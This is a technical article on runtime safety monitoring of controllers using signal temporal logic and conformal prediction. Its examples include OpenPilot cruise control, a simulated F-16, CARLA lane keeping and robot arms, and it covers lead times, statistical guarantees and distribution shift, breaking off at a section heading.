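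In 94 of 100 simulated days, the monitor reached a verdict on the combined rule before the simulation ended. This cut total simulation time from 11.6 to 10.1 seconds, but the monitoring took 92 seconds, so it did not save time overall. The monitoring would not burden a pump, because it takes a few milliseconds per reading on a desktop processor and the readings are five minutes apart.

The alarm at 20:55 came after the patient had spent six hours above 180 mg/dL. A monitor could warn earlier by using the number of minutes left in the day's allowance, which was 60 when the third spell began. The robustness interval does not include this number because it measures the margin in mg/dL.

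## Adaptive cruise control: the same method with seconds to spare

A fault in the insulin controller took about three hours to endanger a simulated patient, but a car that fails to brake can hit the one in front within seconds. In the journal version of their study, Zhou and colleagues also applied their method to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car when it comes up behind another. The controller was OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which drivers use on public roads. OpenPilot also steers, but this monitor checks only acceleration and braking.

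### Six rules for following another car

Besides the command, the rules use headway time and relative speed. Headway time is the distance to the car in front divided by the controlled car's speed, so 40 metres at 20 m/s is a headway of 2 seconds. Relative speed is the controlled car's speed minus the speed of the car in front, so it is positive when the gap is shrinking.

A hazard analysis like the one for the pump identified two hazards. The car can get too close to the one in front, or it can stop for no reason and be hit from behind. Each of the six rules has its own headway threshold, and all the fitted thresholds lie between 2 and 3 seconds.

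| Headway time | Gap | Relative speed | Forbidden command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below threshold | shrinking | rising | anything except braking | too close |
| below threshold | shrinking | steady | anything except braking | too close |
| below threshold | shrinking | falling | accelerating | too close |
| above threshold | growing | rising | anything except accelerating | needless stop |
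| above threshold | growing | steady | anything except accelerating | needless stop |
| above threshold | growing | falling | braking | needless stop |

The fourth and sixth rules appear to be swapped. When relative speed is falling and the gap is growing, the car is dropping back faster and faster, yet the rule for that case only forbids braking. When the car is already regaining speed on the one in front, the rule requires acceleration. The first three rules, by contrast, require a stronger response when the situation is getting worse.

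The rules use the sign of the relative speed but not its size. Suppose a car at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) is 40 metres behind another, a headway of 2.2 seconds, and the threshold is 2.5 seconds. If the controller holds the car's speed, it breaks the second rule whether the car in front is moving at 15 m/s, which leaves about 14 seconds before a collision, or is stationary, which leaves 2.2 seconds. The rules also ignore how hard the car brakes, so a car that brakes too gently to stop in time breaks none of them.

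*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) contains an earlier table of dangerous commands for OpenPilot. That table also classes not braking as hazardous when the headway is long but the gap is shrinking. The six rules omit this case. The omission avoids an alarm every time the car comes up behind slower traffic, but a fast approach to a stationary car triggers no alarm until the headway falls below the threshold.

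### Why the monitor checks several commands together

In the simulation, each command lasts 0.2 seconds. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for that long adds only 0.4 m/s, which rarely matters if the next command is to brake. Zhou and colleagues therefore judge several commands together, as in the revised pump monitor. The monitor condenses the recent readings and commands, for example by averaging them, and applies the rules to the result.

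Checking sequences of commands made the pump monitor more accurate, but in the car it did slightly worse than checking one command at a time, with an F1 per run of 0.93 compared with 0.95. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the sequence length has to suit the system. In a fast system, one or a few bad commands may be enough to cause harm, and a monitor that averages over a longer period can miss them.

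### 4,800 faulty drives

The team simulated four situations that the US road safety agency considers high-risk. The car in front drove at a steady 40 mph, sped up and then slowed, slowed and then sped up, or braked to a stop. Each run covered 30 seconds of driving. The team injected 1,200 faults per situation, of the same kinds as for the pump. Of the 4,800 runs, 39.9% ended in a hazard, on average 6.4 seconds after the fault. In 81% of the simulated cases, OpenPilot gave no alert before the collision.

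For the pump, a hazard was a period of high risk that usually came well before any injury. For the car, Zhou and colleagues recorded a hazard when the distance to the car in front reached zero, or when the car stopped with more than about 100 metres of clear road ahead. When the distance reaches zero, the hazard is the collision itself, so no time is left to prevent harm once the lead time runs out.

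| Monitor | False alarm rate per reading | Miss rate per reading | F1 per reading | F1 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules, fitted thresholds | below 1% | 5% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Six rules, thresholds not fitted | 29% | 12% | 0.66 | – |
| Vehicle model with braking threshold | 1% | 90% | 0.17 | – |
| Simple neural network | 1% | 11% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 1% | below 1% | 0.99 | 0.93 |

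The fitted rules raised the alarm an average of 2 to 3 seconds before the hazard. The vehicle model's average lead time was negative, so its alarm typically came after the hazard.

The recurrent network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that received one second of readings at a time, was slightly more accurate than the rules. It missed almost no hazards, while the rules missed about one in twenty. Its training and test runs came from the same four situations, so the comparison does not show how accurate it would be in others. The rules were far quicker to compute, taking 2.6 microseconds against the network's 18 milliseconds. A car at 40 mph travels only about 30 centimetres in 18 milliseconds, so this delay hardly affects the warning. But OpenPilot's main control loop runs 100 times a second, so the network was too slow to run in every cycle on the computer Zhou and colleagues used.

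Training the networks to respect the rules mostly helped for the pump, but for cruise control it lowered the recurrent network's F1 from 0.99 to 0.95. The training used the rules before their thresholds had been fitted, and the unfitted rules raised false alarms on 29% of safe readings.

The fitted rules raised a false alarm in 4% of safe runs, each at most 30 seconds long. At that rate a driver would get about five false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving should cause fewer, since the simulated situations were deliberately risky.

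As with the pump, simulated attackers who knew the rules and thresholds could not cause a hazard without triggering the monitor.

### Why the vehicle model missed nine hazards in ten

The model-based monitor uses an equation that calculates the car's own speed from the accelerator, the brake, the slope of the road and the forces that slow the car. It raises an alarm if the car would brake at 3 m/s² for at least one second. Neither the equation nor the threshold includes the distance to the car in front.

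Suppose a fault sets the brake command to zero as the car approaches stationary traffic. The equation correctly predicts that the car will not slow down much, but the monitor raises no alarm because it responds only to hard braking. If the fault ends and the controller then brakes hard, the alarm sounds, perhaps too late to help. A useful warning depends on how hard the car needs to brake. Rubaiyat and colleagues describe OpenPilot's own forward collision warning as working on this basis.

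The 90% miss rate is therefore weak evidence against model-based prediction in general. If the state included the gap and the relative speed, the feasible sets of Yu and colleagues could identify the moment when no permitted braking can prevent contact. Such a monitor would have to assume how hard the car in front might brake, but it would at least predict the right quantity.

Even a very simple model can work if it includes the gap. Dividing the gap by the relative speed gives the time to collision, provided neither car changes speed. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation for simulated emergency braking with a newer version of OpenPilot. False data made the car in front seem further away than it was, and without any protection every run ended in an accident. Emergency braking prevented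 all of them when it had an independent sensor, but only 19% when it used the same false data as OpenPilot. The formula was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the measurement of the gap.

### Lead time and recovery time

A warning is useful only if the lead time exceeds the total time needed for sensing, decision and recovery. Zhou and colleagues assume that the driver takes over after an alarm, but they did not simulate this takeover for the car. They consider a lead time of 2 to 3 seconds safe because it matches the recommended headway.

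That headway is meant for following a car at the same speed. When the car in front brakes, it also needs distance to stop, so the driver behind mainly has to allow for a delay in reacting. A driver approaching a stationary car also has to allow for the whole stopping distance.

A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) towards a stationary one needs about 6 seconds and 53 metres to stop at a deceleration of 3 m/s². At 8 m/s², which is emergency braking on a dry road, it needs 2.2 seconds and 20 metres. The lead time is the time to impact if the car kept its speed. A car braking steadily to a stop averages half its original speed, so its stopping distance equals the distance it would cover at its original speed in half the stopping time. The lead time it needs is therefore the delay before braking plus half the stopping time.

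The table uses a delay of 2.5 seconds for a driver, the average that Chen and colleagues adopt, and an assumed 0.3 seconds for an automatic system.

| Response | Delay (s) | Half the stopping time (s) | Lead time needed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, 3 m/s² | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Driver, 8 m/s² | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Automatic, 3 m/s² | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Automatic, 8 m/s² | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

With 2 to 3 seconds of warning, only automatic emergency braking stops the car in time. A very alert driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.1 seconds, about the lower end of that range. Drivers need less time if the car in front is moving, because they only have to slow to its speed. If it is travelling at a steady 20 mph, the average driver needs 3.1 seconds with emergency braking.

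OpenPilot could not carry out the emergency stop through its normal commands because its safety checks block any deceleration above 3.5 m/s². The limit prevents a faulty command from braking too hard. At 3.5 m/s², an automatic stop from 40 mph needs 2.9 seconds of warning, twice as much as at 8 m/s². A monitor that has to intervene late therefore needs a way to bypass the limit and brake harder.

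Rubaiyat and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that drivers generally have enough time to react. In their tests with faulty sensor data, OpenPilot's alerts came on average 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the driving situation, and they compared this with an average reaction time of 1.8 seconds. But the comparison leaves out braking, which adds between 1.1 and 3 seconds in the example above. OpenPilot also gave no alert in 30.5% of the hazardous runs.

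Chen and colleagues account for braking by adding the whole stopping time to the reaction time, which is more cautious than adding half. In fault-free runs, their formula required a warning 3.2 to 4.5 seconds before a collision. When the car in front suddenly braked to a stop, OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 fault-free runs even though the warning had sounded.

With false distance data, a simulated driver with the average reaction time prevented 40% of accidents, while emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented 100%. Shortening the reaction time from 3.5 seconds to one second raised the driver's share only from 42% to 53%. The driver with the average reaction time braked in only 66% of the runs, so many of the failures had to do with whether the driver received a cue in time. The simulated drivers followed fixed rules, and a real driver might notice the danger earlier or look away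 at the wrong moment.

### Estimating how much time is left

The right response depends on the time available. The recurrent network that estimates this time had an average error of 45 minutes for the pump but only 0.12 seconds for the car, which is precise enough to separate most of the cases in the table above. With four seconds left, the system could alert the driver and an emergency stop should still succeed, but with two seconds left, the system would have to brake by itself.

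The same filter used for the pump, which discards alarms when the predicted hazard is too far off, reduced the false alarm rate by 61.3%. The limit can be, for example, the average time from fault to hazard, which is 6.4 seconds for the car. The filter could also discard genuine early warnings, and Zhou and colleagues do not report its effect on the miss rate. A limit of 6.4 seconds should have little effect on genuine warnings, because the monitor checks the rules again at the next reading. If the danger persists, the predicted time to the hazard soon falls below the limit and the alarm sounds, with more time left than any response in the table requires. A limit of two seconds would remove more false alarms but leave the driver no time to respond.

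An engineer can also choose the warning time first and then learn rules that give that much warning. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues did this in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2025) for a simulated car that follows another using a camera. They removed the last 100 simulation steps from each recording and searched for STL rules that could predict from the remaining steps whether the car would get too close or fall too far behind. On average, the learned rules caught 53 of 69 violations. An engineer can match the number of removed steps to the recovery time and then test how many violations the monitor would miss with that much warning.

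## A fighter aircraft and a self-driving car: forecasts with a statistical guarantee

The cruise-control network estimated the time left before a hazard with an average error of 0.12 seconds, but an average does not limit how wrong the next estimate can be. Deshmukh and colleagues objected to monitors that rely on predictions for this reason in 2015. Deshmukh later co-wrote a paper that answers the objection, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023). Its method forecasts the rest of a trajectory with a neural network and uses past forecast errors to bound the next one. It needs recordings of earlier runs but, unlike the monitors that compute feasible sets, no equation for the machine.

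### Bounding the next error

The monitor uses conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking errors. Suppose an engineer knows the forecast errors of 19 earlier runs, and a new run begins. If all 20 errors come from the same process, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 20. There is therefore a 95% probability that the new error is no larger than the largest of the 19 earlier ones.

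Statisticians call the errors exchangeable if every ordering is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network. A poor network has larger errors, which lead to a looser bound.

For k earlier runs and a failure level δ, such as 5%, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

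p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a δ of 5%, p is 19. With fewer runs, p is greater than k and there is no finite bound. The runs that supply these errors are the calibration runs. They must be separate from the runs that trained the network, because a network usually makes smaller errors on its own training data.

### From a forecast to a verdict

Lindemann and colleagues describe two ways to apply this to an STL rule. Both append the forecast to the readings so far, as Dokhanchi and colleagues' drone monitor did.

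The direct method bounds the error in the robustness. For each calibration run, it computes

R = robustness of the forecast trajectory − robustness of the actual trajectory,

which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. If C is the value of R at position p, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ

actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C.

The monitor clears a run if the predicted robustness exceeds C, because the actual robustness should then be positive. Otherwise it raises an alarm. For the rule "always at least 750 metres of altitude", robustness is the lowest altitude minus 750. If C were 35 metres, the monitor would clear a run only if the forecast stayed above 785 metres. This resembles the tightened thresholds discussed earlier, but the monitor applies the threshold to the forecast instead of the present reading, and past errors determine how much to tighten it.

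The indirect method first bounds every future state. For each of the H time steps ahead, it measures the error as the distance between the forecast state and the actual one. All H bounds have to hold at once, so each step gets a failure level of δ/H. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, and so at most δ. Together, the bounds form a tube around the forecast. The monitor gives each predicate its lowest margin inside the tube and combines these margins with the usual minimum and maximum rules. The engineer must first rewrite the rule without "not", because negation would turn a lowest margin into a highest one.

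The table shows an invented forecast at four of the time steps.

| Time ahead (s) | Forecast altitude (m) | Tube radius (m) | Lowest altitude in the tube (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 10 | 890 |
| 1.0 | 840 | 30 | 810 |
| 1.5 | 800 | 60 | 740 |
| 2.0 | 790 | 100 | 690 |

With a C of 35 metres, the direct method clears this run with 5 metres to spare. The indirect method does not, because the tube reaches down to 690 metres. But it also shows when a violation may start and, for a rule with several predicates, which of them may fail. Because the tube does not depend on the rule, an engineer can change the rule without recalibrating as long as the horizon stays the same, whereas the direct method needs a new C for every rule. Neither method requires retraining the network.

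### Two seconds ahead in an F-16

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. They chose the starting altitude, speed, orientation and rates of rotation at random. A recurrent network, trained on 1,520 runs, forecast the altitude from earlier altitudes alone. They used another 5,680 runs for calibration and 100 for testing.

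The rule required the altitude to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds (200 time steps at 100 steps per second). Each forecast started 2.3 seconds into the run, and the failure level was 5%.

| | Direct method | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure level for each bound | 5% | 5% / 200 = 0.025% |
| Position of the error it uses | ⌈5,681 × 0.95⌉ = 5,397 | ⌈5,681 × 0.99975⌉ = 5,680 |
| Fewest calibration runs possible | 19 | 3,999 |

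The direct method ignores the 283 largest errors. The indirect method uses the largest error at every time step, so a single unusual run can widen the tube. This method would need 7,999 calibration runs before it could use the second-largest error instead.

The direct method's bound on the robustness held in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the 95 that the theory predicts. The indirect method gave lower estimates of the robustness, as expected from its wider margins. Neither method cleared a run that then broke the rule, but the same would be true of a monitor that never cleared any run. Lindemann and colleagues report no miss rate or false alarm rate.

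The forecast gives at most two seconds of warning before the aircraft drops below 750 metres. An aircraft diving at 150 metres per second then takes another five seconds to reach the ground, which is the actual hazard. Most of the warning time in that case comes from the engineer's choice of altitude, as it came from the choice of rule in the heater example.

### Two lane-keeping controllers

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, and two neural-network controllers that steer a car through a long 180-degree left turn. One learned by imitating example drives. The other used a control barrier function, a learned function that identifies safe states and restricts the commands to keep the car in them. Random noise disturbed the controls. Each controller had 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing.

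Both rules apply after the first ten seconds. The limit rule requires the car to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane's centre. Under the recovery rule, a car that strays 1.25 metres or more from the centre must return to less than 1.25 metres within five seconds and then stay that close for five seconds.

| Controller and rule | Test runs in which the bound held | Runs the monitor cleared that broke the rule |
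|---|---|---|
| Imitation, limit | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, limit | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation, recovery | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, recovery | 92 of 100 | 2 |

These results come from the direct method. At a failure level of 5%, the indirect method needs at least 20H − 1 calibration runs to predict H steps ahead, so 200 runs would have been enough for only ten steps. Lindemann and colleagues left out the indirect method because CARLA runs in real time, which makes data slow to collect.

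The lowest figure, 92, is consistent with the theory. Even if the true rate is 95%, a test of 100 runs gives 92 or fewer about one time in eight. The true rate also varies with the calibration set. The 95% is an average over all the sets an engineer might have collected, but a real monitor uses only one. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, point out that the rate for a single set follows a known distribution. By this distribution, about one set in ten leads to a failure rate above 7% when the set has 200 runs. With the 5,680 runs of the F-16 test, the failure rate is almost always between 4.4% and 5.6%.

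*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) measures this effect in an experiment. A related method kept the average risk within its target, but the risk exceeded the target for about 21% of the individual calibration sets. A stricter criterion reduced this share to 0.11%.

### What the 5% refers to

If the bound holds for a run, the monitor can clear the run only if the run satisfies the rule. So if the monitor clears a run that then violates the rule, the bound failed for that run. Such runs make up at most 5% of all runs, which is the only safety guarantee the direct method gives.

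When failures are rare, a monitor can meet the guarantee without detecting any of them. Suppose an aircraft makes 10,000 flights and breaks the altitude rule on 100 of them. A monitor that clears every flight is wrong on 1% of them, which is within the 5% bound, but it misses all 100 violations.

The miss rate, by contrast, is the share of violating runs that the monitor clears. If a share β of all runs violate the rule, the miss rate is at most δ/β. With a δ of 5% and a β of 1%, that limit is 500%, so it excludes no possible miss rate. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% with the same β, the engineer would need to know β, set δ to 0.1% and use at least 999 calibration runs.

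Lindemann and colleagues mention in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional, meaning that they refer to all runs and not only to the ones the monitor clears. A cleared run may therefore be less than 95% likely to be safe. For example, if the monitor clears only a fifth of all runs, and 5% of all runs are cleared wrongly, then a quarter of the runs it clears will break the rule. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. If the network forecasts badly, C becomes so large that the monitor clears almost nothing.

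### Choosing the error to bound

An engineer can bound the miss rate directly by calibrating only on unsafe runs. The rank argument then applies to a new unsafe run among earlier unsafe runs, so the bound doesn't depend on how rare they are.

Feldman and colleagues built a monitor with a statistical guarantee for a simulated drone. A person watches recordings and stops each one when the drone becomes unsafe. The monitor then scores the drone's current state as its distance to the nearest unsafe recorded state minus its distance to the nearest safe one, and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold so that, on average over calibration sets, at most a share ε of unsafe runs pass without an alarm. If a share β of all runs become unsafe, the chance that a run becomes unsafe without an alarm is at most ε × β.

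In one test, the drone flew among obstacles that its controller had no information about, and 52% of the recorded flights ended in a collision. With 25 unsafe recordings and an ε of 20%, the monitor was tested on 50 new flights and raised an alarm before any collision could occur. Frequent alarms were unavoidable because so many of the flights were dangerous.

The theorem only guarantees an alarm by the moment the drone becomes unsafe, which could leave no time to react. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) aim for an earlier alarm by calibrating on the state 0.25 seconds before each failure. In their simulation, a test pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, for a second each, in an aircraft whose exact properties are unknown. The manoeuvre becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity.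 With 50 unsafe runs for calibration, the measured miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. But even the very alert driver in the cruise-control example needed a second to react, so 0.25 seconds would help an automatic system more than a pilot.

They also tried a simpler score, the forecast acceleration, which separated safe from unsafe runs at least as well as the comparison with recorded states did. This score differs from the predicted robustness of the acceleration rule only by a constant, so an engineer could calibrate the forecasts of Lindemann and colleagues in the same way, using only runs that violate the rule.

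The choice of calibration runs decides which error the guarantee limits.

| Calibration runs | What the guarantee limits | A useless monitor that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | Share of all runs that the monitor clears and that break the rule | One that clears everything, if violations are rare |
| Unsafe runs only | Miss rate | One that always raises an alarm |
| Successful runs only | False alarm rate | One that never raises an alarm |

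Several monitors for robot arms calibrate on successful runs. One of them, *SAFE* (2025), has to detect failures in tasks absent from its training and calibration data, and the paper acknowledges that scores for new tasks may follow a different distribution. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also acknowledges this, but found that the scores of successful runs looked similar on known and new tasks.

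Guarding against rare failures takes many calibration runs, whichever method is used. With N unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate that Feldman and colleagues can enforce is 1/(N + 1), so limiting the miss rate to 5% requires 19 unsafe runs. If 1% of runs are unsafe, collecting 19 takes about 1,900 runs. For the same limit, the direct method would need a δ of 0.05%, which requires 1,999 calibration runs. If one run in 100,000 is unsafe, both methods need about two million. Making failures more frequent in a simulator would produce unsafe runs faster, but those runs might not resemble the unsafe runs that occur in service.

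### When conditions change

The rank argument fails if conditions in the new run differ from those in the old ones, for instance if the weather is different, or if the method was calibrated in a simulator and the new run is in a real aircraft. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends both methods to limited changes in conditions.

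They measure the change with a statistical distance between the old and new distributions of trajectories. The simplest such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is 5%, an event that occurs in 90% of the old runs occurs in at least 85% of the new ones. To have a bound that holds in 95% of new runs, the engineer therefore needs one that holds in 100% of the old ones. In general, for a distance of ε, the position of the error becomes

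p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

The distance must be smaller than the failure level. If it is not, no finite number of calibration runs gives a bound.

Zhao and colleagues first tested this on an artificial example, a single simulated F-16 flight with random noise added to its altitude. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They estimated the distance at 14.2% and chose a failure level of 20%. With 2,000 calibration runs, the extended direct method uses the 1,885th smallest error, while the original uses the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, only the extended version reached the target of 80%.

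The main test used a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up a box, carries it past a human inspector and puts it down. The STL rule requires the box to come within 0.9 metres of the inspector at some point, to move slowly whenever it is that close, and to end near its target. Between calibration and testing, Zhao and colleagues moved the 20-by-20-centimetre area in which the box could start by one centimetre along each axis. The old and new areas overlap by about 90%, so the distance between the two distributions of starting positions is almost 10%. The distributions of forecast errors differed less, with estimated distances of 5.1% for the direct method and 7.6% for the indirect one.

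All these figures are above 5%. If Zhao and colleagues had used the failure level of the first F-16 test, a shift of one centimetre would have left them with no bound. They used 20%, so the bound may fail in one run out of five.

The distance is hard to know. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but only to check their method. An engineer who has 800 runs under the new conditions could calibrate on those instead. The researchers suggest treating the distance as a setting that the engineer chooses. The guarantee then depends on whether the chosen value is large enough.

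The same paper improves the indirect method in a way that is useful even when conditions do not change. The improved method divides the error at each time step by a typical size for that step and keeps only the largest result from each run. This leaves one number per run, so a single bound replaces the separate bounds for each step, and δ need not be divided by H. With this improvement, the indirect method could have used position 5,397 instead of the largest error in the first F-16 test, and it would also have worked with the 200 calibration runs from CARLA. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the work on changing conditions to rules about space as well as time.

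### A guarantee for every time step

All the F-16 and CARLA results come from a single forecast at a fixed moment in each run. A monitor in service makes a new forecast at every step, and each one is another chance to be wrong. At 100 steps per second, it makes 1,000 forecasts in ten seconds. Dividing a failure level of 5% equally among them would require at least 19,999 calibration runs.

Taking the largest value from each run solves this problem too, provided the runs have limited length. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a threshold based on the highest score in each successful run, which limits the chance of a false alarm at any time during a new successful run. This threshold is higher, so alarms come later. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), which uses camera images,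 also distinguishes a guarantee for one random moment from a guarantee for a whole run.

A machine that runs indefinitely needs a stronger guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stay below a chosen level, however long the monitor runs. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that conformal monitors for STL lack this guarantee and present a monitor that provides it within each run.

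Their monitor checks a barrier certificate instead of an STL rule. The certificate is a function of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value never rises from one step to the next, its starting value limits the probability that the machine ever becomes unsafe. The function is often a neural network trained on data, so it may be wrong, or may become wrong if conditions change after training.

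The monitor tests the certificate by placing bets against it. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each step, multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (rise in the function's value),

where it chooses the size of the bet, λ, before it sees the new value. As long as the certificate is valid, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. An occasional rise makes little difference, but a series of rises multiplies the stake quickly.

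Here a false alarm means an alarm raised while the certificate is valid, so an alarm without a hazard does not always count as false. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs, although no run became unsafe. The method also sets no limit on missed hazards.

They then connected the monitor to a protective stop on a simulated robot arm. A neural network controlled the arm, and six kinds of fault turned the network's commands in the wrong direction or pushed the hand. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. The engineer can lower the alarm threshold early in the run to get faster alarms, or raise it to avoid unnecessary ones.

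| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs, out of 180 with faults |
|---|---|---|
| No protective stop | – | 46% |
| Higher early in the run | 10% | 36% |
| Constant | 10% | 22% |
| Lower early in the run | 27% | 11% |

The safest setting has the weakest limit on false alarms, although no run without a fault set off an alarm. In one run, the alarm came 52 steps before the arm would have left the workspace. In some others, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. The stop also did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in about 6% of the faulty runs with the stop and 7% without it.

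### When an alarm changes the machine's behaviour

Up to the first intervention, a run develops as a calibration run would, so the guarantee holds for the first verdict. After the intervention, the machine may enter states that it never reached during calibration, and the forecast errors recorded then may no longer be typical.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes a filter that intervenes continually. A neural network sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 to hold a given airspeed. At every step, the filter forecasts the airspeed, adds a conformal error margin and picks a throttle setting that should still satisfy an STL rule. In the most difficult test, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target for the last five seconds, despite sensor noise, delays and a change in the simulated aerodynamics. The network satisfied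 the rule in 12 of 20 runs by itself, in 15 with a simple limit on how fast the throttle may change, and in 19 with the conformal filter. The four-run advantage over the simple limit could be due to chance. In normal conditions, the conformal filter lengthened the response time to a new target speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

The method does not provide the strong probabilistic guarantee that Beirami and Islam describe. They calibrated it on runs without the filter and under normal conditions, so the calibration data include neither the filter's effect nor the difficult conditions. The filter also chains together six one-step forecasts, each with a failure level of 30%. These levels add up to 180%, so their sum does not limit the chance of a failure somewhere in the sequence. The evidence for the filter is the result of the 20 runs.

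One way to restore a guarantee is to give more weight to the calibration runs that most resemble the machine's new behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this when a controller changes in response to the data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) argues that the resulting guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets and may fail for the set the engineer has.

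*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) instead limits the effect of each change in behaviour. In its example, a car plans its path around a pedestrian and keeps a safety distance based on past forecast errors. But the pedestrian reacts to the car. If the car drives faster because the errors were small, the pedestrian may behave differently, and then those errors no longer apply.

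The method starts with a plan that keeps the car a safe distance from the pedestrian, for example two metres. The car drives with this plan several times and records how far the pedestrian strays from the forecast. Before it changes the plan, it calculates how much the change could alter the pedestrian's path and adds this amount to the safety distance. The calculation requires known limits on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car's movements.

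The guarantee holds for the particular calibration set with a chosen confidence, rather than only on average over calibration sets, but it requires more data. For a failure level of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the car needs at least 600 runs with each new plan. The method also fixes every plan before the run begins, so the guarantee does not cover a controller that changes its plan mid-run in response to an alarm.

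## Cameras and hidden quantities: monitoring what no sensor reports directly

Lindemann and colleagues' monitors received the aircraft's altitude and the car's distance from its lane centre as numbers. A robot among pedestrians often has only camera images, but its safety rule depends on the distance to the nearest person. An engineer can train a neural network to estimate that distance and give the estimate to an ordinary STL monitor. The verdict then has to allow for the network's errors. A bound on the robustness of one rule no longer applies if the operator changes the rule.

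### One network for a family of rules

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues train and calibrate one network for a family of rules. Their main test is a simulated crossroad, where a robot drives to its goal while three pedestrians converge on it. The monitor receives 64-by-64-pixel overhead images, some degraded by fog, compression or noise. Seven predicates describe the situation, including clearance in several directions and the robot's speed margin.

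Each rule in the family combines fixed timed parts with "and" and "or". A part applies "historically" or "once" to one predicate over the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 time steps, so 7 predicates, 2 operators and 5 periods give 70 parts. For example, a rule might be "the way ahead has been clear for the last 4 steps, and the robot has been at its goal at some time in the last 16". The network predicts the robustness of all 70 parts from the latest four images, and the monitor combines these values by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". All 70 values are necessary because each part is itself a rule in the family.

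The heater rule would fit this scheme in its past-time form because that form joins two timed parts with "or": "the flow was at least 0.2 exactly three seconds ago, or the power has been below 0.5 at some time since". A rule that nests one timed operator inside another fits only if the engineer adds the nested expression as another part and retrains the network.

### Why the errors do not add up

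Suppose a rule requires that the way ahead has been clear, and that either the left side has been clear or the robot has recently been slow. The values in the table are invented, and none of the predictions is more than 0.5 too high.

| Part | True robustness | Predicted | Predicted minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ahead | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Clear on the left | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Recently slow | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
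| Whole rule | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The value for the whole rule is the minimum of the first number and the maximum of the other two. Every number in the last column is at or below the true one. This holds for the last entry because lowering the inputs of a minimum or maximum never raises the result. Since every input drops by 0.5, the result also drops by exactly 0.5, however many parts the rule has. If the rule added the three values instead, the error could reach 1.5.

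To find the amount to subtract, Hoxha and colleagues scale the errors of the parts and keep only the largest from each calibration run, as Zhao and colleagues did with the errors at different time steps. A conformal bound on this largest scaled error covers all 70 parts at once, and therefore every rule in the family. For a particular rule, the monitor can recalculate the bound from the stored errors of only the parts that the rule uses. This gives a tighter bound without new data, but it holds only for that rule. The results below use these rule-specific bounds.

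Calibration still requires the true distances. The simulator provides them for all 1,000 calibration runs, but with a real robot, someone would have to measure them.

### Predicting a period or remembering it

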